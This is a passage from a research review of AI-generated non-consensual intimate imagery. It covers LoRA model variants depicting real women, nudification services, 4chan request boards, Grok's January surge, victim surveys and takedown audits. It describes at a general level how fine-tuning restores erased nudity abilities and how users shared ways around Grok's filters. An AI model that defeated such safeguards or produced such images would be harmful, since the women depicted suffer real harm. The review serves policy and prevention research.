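A hosted generator's filters run on the company's computers, and users can't reach the image model without going through them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs everything on their own machine and can leave the filters out. The developer has no account to suspend and doesn't see the requests. If it later finds a flaw, it can publish a safer version but can't replace the copies people already have.

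Safeguards inside the model, such as an erased concept, last only until someone trains the model further. That used to need expensive equipment, but a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) made it cheap. A model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers. Instead of changing a table W, the user trains two much smaller tables, B and A, and the program adds their product to the original:

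W′ = W + BA

If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it holds a million numbers. If B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, the user trains only 16,000 numbers. The result is a small add-on that anyone with the same base model can download and use. Many add-ons teach a model a drawing style, but the same method can teach it one woman's face or restore an ability to draw nudity that the developer had removed.

### Variants that depict real people

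Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched two large hosting sites for model variants that depict real people. On one site, uploaders had tagged 34,439 variants "Celebrity" by the end of 2024, and users had downloaded these almost 15 million times in about two years. Four in five of these variants were LoRA add-ons.

The researchers read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of two popular model families from both sites and judged that 2,083 depicted a real person. Of these, 2,008 (96%) depicted a woman, and no description mentioned her consent.

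Some popular variants needed about 200 photographs of the person, but many uploaders reported using as few as 20. One tutorial advertised training in 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Many people who aren't famous have posted 20 photographs of themselves, and one variant depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The team made no images, for ethical reasons, so its count doesn't show how many variants people used for sexual pictures. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants "sexy" and well under 1% "nude", but they had a reason to avoid such tags because the site prohibited suggestive depictions of real people. Ding and colleagues go too far in describing the variants as designed to make NCII, since the same file can produce an ordinary portrait. Still, nearly all the subjects are women, which an interest in ordinary portraits would hardly explain.

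A few people uploaded many of the "Celebrity" variants. One account had uploaded 975, while half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one. A host could therefore remove many variants by banning a few accounts, but people would still have the copies they had saved. The site banned all models of real people in spring 2025, and Ding and colleagues report that users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

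### Services that sell undressing

Using an undressing service takes only a photograph and, usually, a payment, while running a model at home takes a suitable computer and some patience. In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) examined 20 of these websites in July 2024. They went through each site page by page but uploaded no photographs and bought nothing, so their results describe what the sites advertised.

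| What the researchers found | Sites, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Specialises in undressing women | 19 |
| Offers automated undressing | 18 |
| Offers to show the person in a sexual act | 9 |
| Offers to change clothing, for example to a bikini | 5 |
| Sells access that other developers can build on | 5 |
| Asks users to confirm that they are adults | 14 |
| Mentions anywhere that the person pictured must consent | 10 |
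| Mentions consent before making the picture | 7 |
| Requires the person pictured to be an adult | 7 |

Gibson and colleagues describe no site that checked consent with the person pictured. At most, sites asked the user to confirm that the person had consented. Seven sites required the person to be an adult, but stated the requirement only in their terms of service. Some sites advertised with phrases such as "your girlfriend", which makes it hard to believe that the operators expected users to upload mainly pictures of themselves.

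In an article for USENIX, a computing association, the same researchers put the average price of a picture at $0.64, compared with $87.50 for a video commissioned on the MrDeepFakes forum. The comparison exaggerates the fall in price because a video takes more work to make than a picture. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that most services gave new users one to five free pictures, then charged 10 to 50 cents for each additional one.

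Gibson and colleagues found sites taking both credit cards and cryptocurrency. The distinction between the two was less clear in 2026, when the Institute for Strategic Dialogue followed the payment process on 28 sites and found card options that passed the money through cryptocurrency companies. This makes it harder for a card network to identify the seller and cut it off. At least four of the 28 sites accepted a messaging app's own currency, which people buy through Apple's and Google's stores. One large site was recruiting people to take payments through their personal accounts.

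The services also depend on mainstream companies in other ways. In July 2025, Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* reviewed 85 sites. According to Ding and colleagues, it found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, that 53 accepted Google's sign-in, and that the trade was worth more than $36 million.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue identified 181 sites that let users turn photographs of real people into sexual images or videos. Together they averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month from December 2025 to March 2026. In 2023 the research company Graphika counted 24 million a month for 34 providers. The Institute infers that the market has grown, which is probably right, but the two totals are a poor measure of how much. The newer count covers five times as many sites, including some general editing tools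 that people also use for harmless purposes, and it probably counts each person once for every site they visited.

### Requests on 4chan

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people post photographs and ask others to make sexual fakes from them. The team collected 80,366 posts from January 27 to March 8, 2026. Its software identified 24,105 sexual fakes, about a third of them videos, and classified 55.8% of the fakes as showing people who were not celebrities. Non-celebrities made up 74.75% of the targets in the 16,876 requests.

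The software that distinguished celebrities from private people was right on 88 of 100 test images. If all its errors were celebrities it failed to recognise, the share of fakes showing private people would fall to about 44%. Private people may therefore not be the majority in the fakes, but they would still be the targets of more than 60% of requests. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) provide separate support for this in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. They read 1,000 opening posts from the same board and found that 86% asked for sexual fakes, often of women whom users described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

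Cui and colleagues contrast their 55.8% with 4.7% in earlier research and conclude that abusers have shifted from celebrities to people they know. The comparison can't establish a shift, because MrDeepFakes, a main subject of the earlier research, allowed only celebrities as targets. Researchers would have found few private people there whatever its users wanted. A 41-day study is also too short to show a trend. Ordinary women may have been the main targets for years in places that nobody had measured.

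However, changes in the technology have clearly put private people at greater risk. Training a variant takes at least 20 or so photographs, while newer tools can undress or animate a person from a single photograph. The 4chan data are consistent with this difference. The team attributed 36% of the fully generated images of celebrities, but only 18% of those of private people, to one version of Stable Diffusion for which people share many celebrity variants. Private people appeared in 60% of the videos, which users typically make from one photograph.

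Open-weight models were the main tools. A commercial detector attributed 42.4% of the fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to one open-weight video model. That model's developers say they filtered inappropriate material out of its training data, but others have since trained it to produce such material. The detector often classifies partly edited photographs as real, so Cui and colleagues left 2,363 undressed photographs out of this analysis. These fakes are the most similar to Grok's edits, and the study doesn't establish which tools made them. Some users did post links to undressing websites and to mainstream chatbots, including Grok.

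Most people on the board requested pictures rather than making them. The team identified 61 named accounts that had each posted at least five fakes, and these accounts produced a fifth of the total. One posted 780. Some of these users told requesters they were more likely to help if given the woman's name and her relationship to the requester, which ties the picture to an identifiable person. Seventeen gave technical advice that could help others start making fakes.

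Face-matching software found a matching picture for 22.6% of requests. The true share is probably higher, because the software would miss unclear faces. The 22.6% amounts to about 67 granted requests a day for pictures of private people.

The team also found links to 1,451 sexual model variants. Almost all led to a single archive. The original host had deleted 63% of the archived variants at least once, but people could still download them.

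### The eleven-part map

Ding and colleagues drew on more than a hundred sources to map the technologies that contribute to AI-generated NCII. They sorted the technologies into 11 kinds with five roles, then tried the map on five news headlines about Grok from January 7 to 9, 2026.

| Role | Kinds of technology | Part in the Grok case |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets, generative models, user interfaces | Grok's model, and the chatbot, app and website that run it |
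| Distribution | Channels such as social networks and deepfake sites | X |
| Spread and discovery | Deepfake-making communities, search engines, advertising platforms, app stores | A chat channel that shared ways around the filters; app stores that offered Grok |
| Infrastructure | Developer platforms, critical service providers | None identified |
| Monetisation | Payment processors | X's paywall |

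The map separates things that are all called "Grok", such as the model and its interfaces. X's paywall covered only one of those interfaces, and it also involved payment processors. Undressing services usually depend on separate companies for these roles, so one company's refusal can disrupt them. With Grok, sister companies controlled the model, its interfaces and the network that published the pictures, so they could have stopped the abuse at several points without anyone else's help.

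But the map doesn't measure how much each technology contributes, or what happens to the others when one disappears. Ding and colleagues recommend research on these "ripple effects", and the argument about displacement depends on them.

### What followed the closure of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed in early May 2025. Its operators wrote that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn and that they had lost too much data to continue. The US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act a week earlier, but nobody has confirmed that this was why the provider left. The site had launched in 2018 as a refuge for Reddit's deepfake community, which Reddit had banned about a week before.

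Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro examined whether the House vote and the closure reduced activity elsewhere. They followed 4chan and two unnamed forums from November 2024 to September 2025. On each site they compared the section for sexual fakes with a weighted mixture of its other adult sections, choosing weights that made the two match as closely as possible before the House vote. The estimated effect in week t is

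Y(t) − Σ w(j) X(j, t)

where Y is the number of posts in the section for fakes, X(j, t) is the number in comparison section j, and the weights w(j) add up to 1.

Activity rose instead of falling. The section on the first forum received 737 more posts a week than the comparison predicted, and 111 more new contributors. On the second forum, the section for AI-generated pictures gained 103 posts a week, but two related sections showed no clear change. The 4chan board gained 3,294 posts a week. To test whether chance could explain these increases, the researchers repeated the analysis on the comparison sections, as if the events had affected them. The 4chan board's change was the most unusual of the ten compared, but chance alone would produce that result one time in ten, so the evidence from 4chan is weaker than the evidence from the other two sites.

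So the closure didn't stop the trade, but it is less clear that MrDeepFakes' users moved to other forums. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a total that works out to about 130 posts a week over the site's seven years. The first forum alone gained more than five times that, so most of the new activity must have come from elsewhere, unless MrDeepFakes had become far busier in its last months.

AI tools were also getting better and more popular throughout the period. That would increase posts in a section for AI fakes but not in one for amateur photographs, and the difference would then look like an effect of the closure. Activity on the first forum had begun to rise relative to the comparison sections in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro think this might reflect anticipation of new laws, but it also fits ordinary growth. They go too far in writing that the Act's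 passage "caused" the increases. The study also measured posting, not viewing, so it can't show whether people who only watched MrDeepFakes' videos found another site or lost interest.

### Does a stricter mainstream tool prevent abuse or move it?

When one tool becomes stricter, people who want a sexual picture of a particular woman still want it and are likely to look elsewhere. An undressing service does what Grok did in January and more, for less than a dollar and with no real check on consent. Model variants have also been hard to remove, since copies survived both deletion by the original hosts and an outright ban.

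The Grok surge is the best evidence on the other side. Many of the users had probably never looked for an undressing service and joined in because the tool was free, was in front of them and was visibly working for others. Undressing services and open-weight models were available throughout 2025. If the surge had come mostly from people already using them, without adding much to the number of pictures made overall, about 200,000 pictures a day would have had to move to X from other tools. That figure uses the lower of the two totals, 1.8 million pictures in nine days.

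Grok was exceptional as a publisher of these pictures, but existing services may still have made more of them. The ten most popular sites received 161 million visits from December 2025 to February 2026, or about 1.8 million a day, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. If one visit in nine produced a picture, those sites matched Grok's daily output at its peak. Oh's much lower figure of 79 images an hour for leading undressing sites may cover only pictures that outsiders could see.

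If every picture that Grok stopped making had led to one extra visit to those ten sites, their traffic would have risen by about 11%. Daily traffic figures from before and after X's restrictions might show displacement on that scale, but the Institute gives only a total for the three months.

Researchers found more than 428,000 posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance between November and the end of March, most of them from late December to January 11. The number fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. Some of the people who stopped asking may have gone to undressing services, while others may have given up or lost interest when the trend passed. The Institute thought Grok had stopped complying, but Fontana and colleagues found it was still granting some abusive requests in February and March, so the remaining users had a reason to keep trying.

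People made 16,876 requests on the 4chan board in six weeks, and most apparently got nothing, although undressing websites would have served them immediately, often with the first picture free. Some wanted a video or enjoyed the company of others doing the same thing, but some presumably didn't know about the websites, didn't trust them or wouldn't pay. If so, small obstacles deter even people who seek out this material, and should deter casual chatbot users more.

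Displacement also doesn't have to be zero for stricter filters to be worthwhile. Suppose a filter blocks N pictures, a share d of them get made elsewhere, and each of those does h times as much harm as the original would have. The harm prevented is then

N × (1 − d × h)

measured in blocked pictures. If half of the pictures move and are equally harmful, the filter still prevents half the harm. If they are twice as harmful, it prevents none. Nobody has measured d or h for Grok.

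The value of h could be above or below 1. A service that offers nudity and sexual acts may turn a request for a bikini picture into something much more explicit, and its operator is unlikely to report a user who uploads a photograph of a child. But abusers have to save the service's picture and publish it themselves, and some won't.

A block on the public account therefore probably prevented much more harm than it displaced for the casual requests that filled X in January. It would do far less to stop someone determined to get an explicit picture of a particular woman, because he can buy one elsewhere for under a dollar.

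## Surveys and interviews: who is harmed and how

The value of a stricter filter depends partly on how much harm each blocked picture would have done. Counts of images can't measure that, so researchers have surveyed the public and interviewed victims and a few of the people who made the pictures. Surveys can't settle the moral question of whether a picture wrongs someone who never learns that it exists.

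### Does a private picture wrong anyone?

In the 1980s the sociologist Liz Kelly argued that sexual violence forms a continuum, with no sharp line between everyday harassment and assault. McGlynn and Rackley extended the idea to abuse involving pictures, and *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) treats sexual deepfakes as a distinct form of that abuse. On this view, fabricating a sexual picture of a woman can harm her just as secretly filming her or leaking a photograph she sent to a boyfriend can, because all three sexualise her without her consent.

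The American legal scholar Danielle Citron describes such acts as violations of sexual privacy, meaning a person's control over who has access to her body and intimate life. A nudified picture reveals nothing true about her body, so the description fits only if privacy also covers how she presents herself sexually to others. Citron thinks it does, because a fake takes that choice away from her. In *Deepfake Abuse and Gendered Digital Creative Violence*, Arora, Miranda Mora and Zarzycka (2026) accept that sharing the picture makes the harm worse, but argue that making it is itself part of the violation.

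One objection is that people have sexual fantasies about acquaintances without asking permission, and few think they need it. A man who makes a picture, shows it to nobody and deletes it seems to have done little more than fantasize with a machine's help. Some victims of other kinds of image-based abuse reason similarly. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) quotes a Dutch woman who saw no problem because the man had kept his footage of her to himself.

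One reply is that a file, unlike a thought, is something other people can find, copy, use as a threat or believe is real. A Polish woman in the same survey was terrified that the material would reach a wider group. Another reply is that people can wrong us without our knowledge, as a man does when he secretly watches his neighbour undress. The comparison is imperfect, because he sees her actual body while an undressing tool invents one, but in both cases someone uses something of hers sexually without asking.

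People who reject the second reply can still accept the first, which is enough to justify a company's refusal. A company can't tell which pictures will stay private, and all ten makers Flynn and colleagues interviewed had shared theirs. The fantasy argument doesn't apply to users who tagged @Grok, because they asked for a public post.

Another objection is based on free expression. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that a sexual image that depicts no real person does not violate anyone's privacy or bodily autonomy. This is a good reason to be careful about banning sexual images of imaginary adults. It does little to defend sexually edited photographs of real women, although sexual satire of a politician would be a harder case.

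### How many people it has happened to

Published estimates run from about 1% of adults to more than a third, mostly because researchers counted different things. The largest survey is the one by Umbach and colleagues, who work at Google and RMIT University in Melbourne. In mid-2023 the polling company YouGov put their questions to 16,693 adults in ten countries, including Australia, Mexico, South Korea and the United States. Respondents said whether, since they turned 18, anyone had done any of five things without their permission:

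- photographed or filmed them in a nude or sexual way
- digitally altered an image of their face or body to show them in a nude or sexual way
- stolen a nude or sexual image from their device or account
- threatened to share such an image
- shared one.

A newer survey, led by Nicola Henry of RMIT, was specifically about AI. It covered more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States, according to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026). RMIT University's *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* discloses that Google's trust and safety researchers are partners in the wider project. For teenagers, Xinhua's *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026) reports on a survey by Adelaide University. The table also includes an older survey from *A multi-country study of image-based sexual abuse*, by Powell,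 Scott and colleagues, which measured abuse of every kind in Britain, Australia and New Zealand.

| Survey | Respondents | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and colleagues | 6,109 people, three countries | Any image-based sexual abuse since age 16 | 37.7% |
| Umbach and colleagues | 16,693 adults, ten countries | Any of the five acts since age 18 | 22.6% |
| Umbach and colleagues | The same adults | Digitally altered nude or sexual image | 8.0% |
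| RMIT, in Xinhua | Over 7,200 adults, three countries | Intimate image made or altered with AI, the sharing of one, or a threat to release one, since age 18 | 7% |
| Adelaide, in Xinhua | Almost 2,000 Australians aged 16 to 18 | AI-related online sexual victimisation of the respondent or a close friend before age 18 | At least 4% |

The figure seems to be much lower when a survey uses the word "deepfake." In an earlier study led by Umbach, only 1.2% of respondents said someone had made deepfake nude or sexual images of them. A woman whose former boyfriend used ordinary editing software to paste her head onto a naked body would report a digitally altered image, but might not call it a deepfake.

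The 8% from 2023 and the 7% from 2026 don't show a decline. They come from different countries, and the 2023 question included edits made without AI, while the 2026 figure adds sharing and threats.

Surveys can overstate uncommon experiences, because even a few careless or joking answers can noticeably raise a small percentage. If the true figure were 4% and 3% of everyone else wrongly said yes, a survey would report about 7%. YouGov removed bots and people who rushed through the questions, which should have reduced this error. Surveys can also undercount, because people can report only the pictures they know about, and that error is harder to fix.

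The Australian figure for teenagers includes close friends, so the share who were victims themselves must be lower. UNICEF's *'Deepfake abuse is abuse'* also gives a figure of 1 in 25, but it covers only children who were victims themselves. In some of the 11 countries studied by UNICEF, Interpol and the child-protection network ECPAT, that share of children said someone had turned images of them into sexual deepfakes within the past year. UNICEF puts the total at 1.2 million children or more, presumably a projection from survey samples.

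Evidence from schools is thinner. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), schools have reported pupils using undressing apps on their classmates, mostly girls, and 17 American educators in one study were increasingly concerned. These reports show that this happens in schools, but they don't measure how often.

### Why more men than women report it

In the RMIT survey, 10.2% of men and 3.8% of women said they had experienced AI-generated abuse. Umbach and colleagues found a smaller gap for altered images (9.4% of men and 6.6% of women), and the Adelaide team found that boys were more likely than girls to be targets when AI was involved. Yet women appear in most of the pictures that researchers have counted. In the Grok conversations that Fontana and colleagues confirmed as abusive, a model classified 80.9% of the people pictured as feminine-looking, and this classification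 was correct in 99.5% of a checked sample.

The surveys and the image counts can both be right, because a woman who appears in 500 fakes counts once in a survey and 500 times in an image count. Men also encounter forms of abuse that don't show up in a public feed. One man told Flynn and colleagues that after a video call with a stranger, someone turned a shirtless photograph from his Facebook page into a fake nude and demanded money. Two of the makers they interviewed had produced sexual pictures of male friends to amuse the rest of the group. Women may also be less likely than men to find out about pictures of themselves, and men may be more likely to answer survey questions carelessly. The published figures don't separate these explanations.

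Women report worse effects than men. In the RMIT survey, they described more fear for their safety and more damage to their mental and physical health. Among victims of any of the five acts in the ten-country survey, women were 1.7 times as likely as men to report harm to their mental health and twice as likely to say the perpetrator had abused them in other ways. Men were more likely to say they were fine with it or found it funny or flattering.

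Almost 87% of victims in the RMIT survey reported at least one effect on their health, relationships, work or finances. In the ten-country survey, 61.4% reported at least one harm. That survey had no option for people who had suffered no harm, and many who chose "other" wrote that they didn't care. Most victims seem to be harmed, and a substantial minority say they are not, though some of that minority may be playing down the harm.

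### What victims describe

Victims often learn about a picture from someone else. One of the 15 victims Flynn and colleagues interviewed in Australia in 2024 was at work when she received messages about an account in her name that mixed her own photographs with fake nudes. Another received a link from a stranger she has never identified. After his relationship with a female employee ended, one of the makers sent fakes of her to chat groups at their workplace and to another group that included her adult daughter, which put her standing at risk both at work and in her family. Four victims described demands for money.

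Most of what is known about the longer-term effects comes from people whose abusers used real images. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2021 study by McGlynn and others, who interviewed 75 people and found social rupture, isolation and a sense of existential threat as well as immediate distress. When respondents to the ten-country survey described harms in their own words, they most often mentioned losing trust in other people, then fear that others would find out, then shame. One woman said she drank more heavily to suppress the memory.

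Arora and colleagues suggest that victims of fabricated images may blame themselves less and be more willing to report the abuse, because a victim who never took an intimate photograph is harder to blame for it. Only two of the six survivors they interviewed had been the subject of deepfakes, so this is more a hypothesis than a finding. The Australian interviews give some reason to doubt it. One maker belonged to an online group that considered a woman "fair game" because she had sold pictures of herself. Three victims went to the police, who took no action. One said the police told her to change her phone number, and another said they told her to delete the photo. Several victims played down what had happened because nobody had touched them.

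Copies and new versions prolong the harm. In Tech Times UK's *'I Felt Utterly Degraded'* (2026), the British broadcaster Narinder Kaur says that more than 20 pornographic fakes of her have circulated on X despite her repeated reports to the police, and that the abuse has affected her family. A generator can also produce new images of child sexual abuse that ended years ago, and hash matching won't recognise them. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) expects victims in these cases to suffer the known effects of circulating abuse images, such as post-traumatic stress and shame, but says it is too early to tell whether AI causes a distinct kind of trauma.

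Ashley St. Clair said that users had sexualised photographs of her with Grok, including one taken when she was a child. She called the images a form of revenge porn and sued xAI, as have the British MP Jess Asato and three teenagers from Tennessee. St. Clair had a large audience and a personal connection to Musk, but the images continued to appear after she objected. A private person complaining under a post, like the woman who told Grok on January 5 to delete a picture of her, had much less leverage.

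The women who speak publicly aren't typical of everyone affected. Fontana and colleagues classified 22.7% of the people in their confirmed cases as private individuals, 25.1% as content creators and 23.9% as celebrities. But the model labeled these roles correctly in only 52% of a checked sample, and the human reviewers often disagreed, so the private share could be much higher or lower. Ding and colleagues describe a "gendered chilling effect" in which women retreat from online spaces for fear of harassment. Victims who withdraw in this way are also the least likely to give interviews.

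### Women in politics

Withdrawal has wider consequences when the victim holds public office. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites in late September 2026 for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. The sites were known for deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures or candid photographs of women taken without consent. The search found 46 women, about one in six of the Parliament's female members, and four men "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. The researchers sorted the results into five categories, and a member could fall into several.

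| Category | What the search found | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Live images | Manipulated sexual images of the member, still online | 8 |
| Gateway page | The member's biography, social media accounts or portrait beside a link to an undressing tool | 22 |
| Active named result | A live page about the member, source pictures, or a forum request for fakes | 11 |
| Leftover record | A search result whose content is gone, or perhaps never existed | 37 |
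| Removed site | A search result from a website that the authorities have taken down | 26 |

Only the first category establishes that a sexual fake was online at the time. All eight members in it were women, or about one woman in 35. Most of the 50 members had at least one result from the last two categories, which are hard to interpret. A leftover record may point to a fake that someone has since deleted, or to an empty page that used a politician's name to attract searches. The headline figure of one in six is therefore an estimate of how many women these websites have targeted in some way, not how many they have shown in fake pornography.

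The other categories still matter. A gateway page puts the woman's portrait next to the means of making a fake, even though the page itself contains none. The audit covered only what Google's search tools could find on 200 websites, so it would have missed pictures in private chats.

The difference between women and men depends much less on these definitions. In the European Parliament, one in six women (46) appeared in the results, compared with about 1% of men (four of an estimated 440). A month earlier, *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) had found a similar pattern among 5,872 members of national parliaments in the European Union, with 138 women (one in 14) and nine men (one in 500) affected. After adjusting for age, prominence, political leaning and other differences, Shultz estimated that women were 33 times as likely as men to be affected. The higher rate for women in the European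 Parliament doesn't necessarily mean that they are at greater risk than women in national parliaments, because the later audit searched more websites.

Ding and colleagues report that a 2024 study by the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, found the same imbalance among members of the US Congress. The study identified sexual deepfakes of 26 members on eleven websites, and 25 of the 26 were women.

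It is harder to establish how many women leave politics as a result. Shultz and colleagues cite research by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, in which 22% of women in politics who had experienced digital violence had considered giving up political work completely. Digital violence here includes threats and insults as well as deepfakes, and the figure counts women who considered leaving rather than women who left. It also excludes women who decided never to stand for office.

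### What the public thinks

In an American survey by Brigham and others, published in 2024, most respondents found it unacceptable to create sexual deepfakes, but fewer objected to searching for or viewing them, as Flynn and colleagues summarise it. Those who found creating them acceptable most often said that it did no harm. Researchers in a later study of three regions concluded that viewing the pictures seemed to have become normal, according to PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*. Women in that study were far more likely to report empathy for the person shown and disgust towards the maker.

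Opinions about sexual deepfakes also depend on the details. In *'It's still abuse'*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) gave 7,231 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States short invented scenarios. Respondents' judgements varied with who the target was, how the target and the maker knew each other, and what the maker did with the picture. Public opinion is therefore an uncertain guide for a company writing rules, because a majority may oppose sexual deepfakes in general and still excuse a particular one.

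### Who makes the pictures

Flynn and colleagues cite their earlier survey of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, in which about 8% admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share a digitally altered sexual image of someone. Men and younger people were more likely to admit it.

For the 2025 study, the team interviewed eight men and two women, aged 22 to 53, who had made sexual deepfakes. A recruitment company found them in its database of research volunteers, so people with more to hide probably didn't take part. Four motives came up in the interviews with makers and victims.

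Money came up only in the victims' accounts of extortion. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro consider financial gain one of the main motives. That is plausible for people who sell fakes or run undressing services, but it can't explain why their customers pay for the pictures.

Curiosity came up only among the makers. Several were struck by how easy the tools were to use, and one described a "little God like buzz" at what they could produce. But curiosity was rarely the only motive, and it doesn't explain why all ten shared the results.

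Revenge appeared as a motive only after a break-up or a rejection. One man put fakes of a former boyfriend on three dating apps because he thought the boyfriend deserved it for cheating. A woman targeted by her former partner saw the pictures as a continuation of his attempts to control her.

Many of the people who made these images cared about their friends' approval. Some wanted to make the group laugh, while one enjoyed being asked how he had made such a convincing picture. His friends admired his skill, and nobody told him not to send the picture.

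Most of the makers could describe how such pictures hurt people, but thought their own case was different. They called their pictures a joke or art, or said that the woman had put her pictures online herself. Some blamed the tools for making it so easy. None had faced legal consequences. Seven of the ten had also committed image-based sexual abuse with real images, so AI alone can't explain the behaviour of most of them. It may still have let them make more pictures and target more people.

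A refusal is probably more likely to stop a curious or joking user than one who wants revenge. Occasional and persistent users both appear to account for much of the abuse on Grok. Fontana and colleagues confirmed 1,526 cases from 839 users. Most of these users appeared only once, but 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56% of the cases. If X had closed each account after its first confirmed case, it would have prevented about 690 cases, or 45%, provided the users didn't come back under new names.

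## Audits of takedown systems, app stores and search engines

When a generator's safeguards fail, the person in the picture can ask the host to remove it. Hosts remove pictures one at a time, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok posted about 190 sexualised pictures a minute around New Year.

### From finding a picture to getting rid of it

The woman in the picture first has to learn that it exists. If the abuse continues, she may pay a service to look for new copies, according to *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

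A victim has to find the right reporting form. For Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, journalists checked 16 apps and platforms in May 2026 and found a way to report fake intimate images on all but one. But Bluesky accepted reports only from people with an account, and Snap's app had no option for deepfakes. Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, found that ads for paid services could push the official forms down the search results.

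The victim then has to show that her request is genuine. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* requires a signature, the picture's location, contact details and a good-faith statement that she did not consent. In 2024, X's nudity form also required official identification. An identification check discourages false reports, but it makes the victim give her identification to the company hosting the abusive image.

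A person or program must then review each report. X allows consensual adult nudity, so the picture alone doesn't show whether it breaks the rules. At the lower January count of 6,700 sexualised pictures an hour, a company that spent one minute on each would need about 112 reviewers working at all times. If people reported only one picture in a hundred, a single reviewer could almost keep up, but most of the pictures would go unreviewed.

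Even a successful report removes only one post. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied how three sites handled removal requests. One forum appeared to ignore them, and another generally complied. Posts on the third, 4chan, disappear within days, probably before a request could take effect, but people can save the pictures and post them elsewhere.

### The audit of X

Li and colleagues tested X's reporting system in 2024 by posting nude pictures of women who did not exist. They generated five pictures, each showing a white woman in her twenties or thirties, and used face recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They posted each picture once from each of ten new accounts, making 50 posts.

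The researchers waited at least ten days to see whether X would act unprompted, then reported each post separately from accounts in the invented women's names. They filed half of the reports through X's form for nonconsensual nudity, with the statement "This is a photo of me". They filed the other half as copyright complaints under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the American law that requires platforms to remove infringing material promptly after a valid notice.

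| Result | Copyright complaints | Nudity complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures removed within 21 days | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Time to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average | — |
| Posting accounts temporarily suspended | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The sample is effectively smaller than 50, because X removed all the copies of each woman's picture within minutes of one another. If X made one decision per woman in each group, the result is five removals in one group and none in the other. A split that extreme would happen by chance less than one time in 100, so the difference between the two routes is convincing. But the audit doesn't establish that X ignores all nudity complaints, because five failures would not be very surprising even if it normally acted on a third of them.

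The invented women had no real identification to give X, which might explain some of the failures. However, X did not reject the nudity reports or ask for more information. The posts averaged only eight views each, and X may have acted faster on pictures that were spreading.

Li, the audit's lead author, told Hindi (2026) in an interview for *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* that "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." The audit's results for copyright claims on X support the first half of that statement. But copyright is a poor substitute for a privacy law. It normally belongs to the photographer, so a woman may have a claim if Grok altered her selfie, but usually not if a friend took the photograph. X also forwards a copyright complaint, including the complainant's name and street address, to the person who posted the picture.

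Copyright notices are much less effective on sites other than X. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *A Law of One's Own* that web hosts removed only 4% of reported URLs within 48 hours. The sites reported most often for noncommercial intimate pictures were small and may have less to lose than X by ignoring a notice.

The audit describes conditions before American law required the removal of intimate images. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of it under the new rules. In May 2026, Indicator found that X had a reporting option specific to the new law, but it checked only the companies' forms, not whether they acted on the reports.

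### The American 48-hour duty

One of the TAKE IT DOWN Act's two main parts makes it a crime to knowingly publish nonconsensual intimate images, real or synthetic. This ban took effect when the president signed the law in May 2025, according to IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*. Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that James Strahler received a 15-year sentence for crimes that involved threats of violence and both real and AI-generated images.

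The second part, in force since May 19, 2026, requires platforms to offer a clear way to request removal and to take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies, as *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises it. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) describes the platforms covered as websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for user-generated content. X clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a private image generator does, since a picture that its user never posts isn't on a forum.

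Many of the pictures that Grok made in January would fall outside the duty even on X. The Act takes its definition of an intimate image from an earlier federal law, which requires the image to show uncovered genitals, pubic areas, anuses or women's nipples, sexual fluids, or sexually explicit conduct. An ordinary edit that puts someone in a bikini or underwear shows none of these. See-through clothing is a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether the body beneath it is "uncovered".

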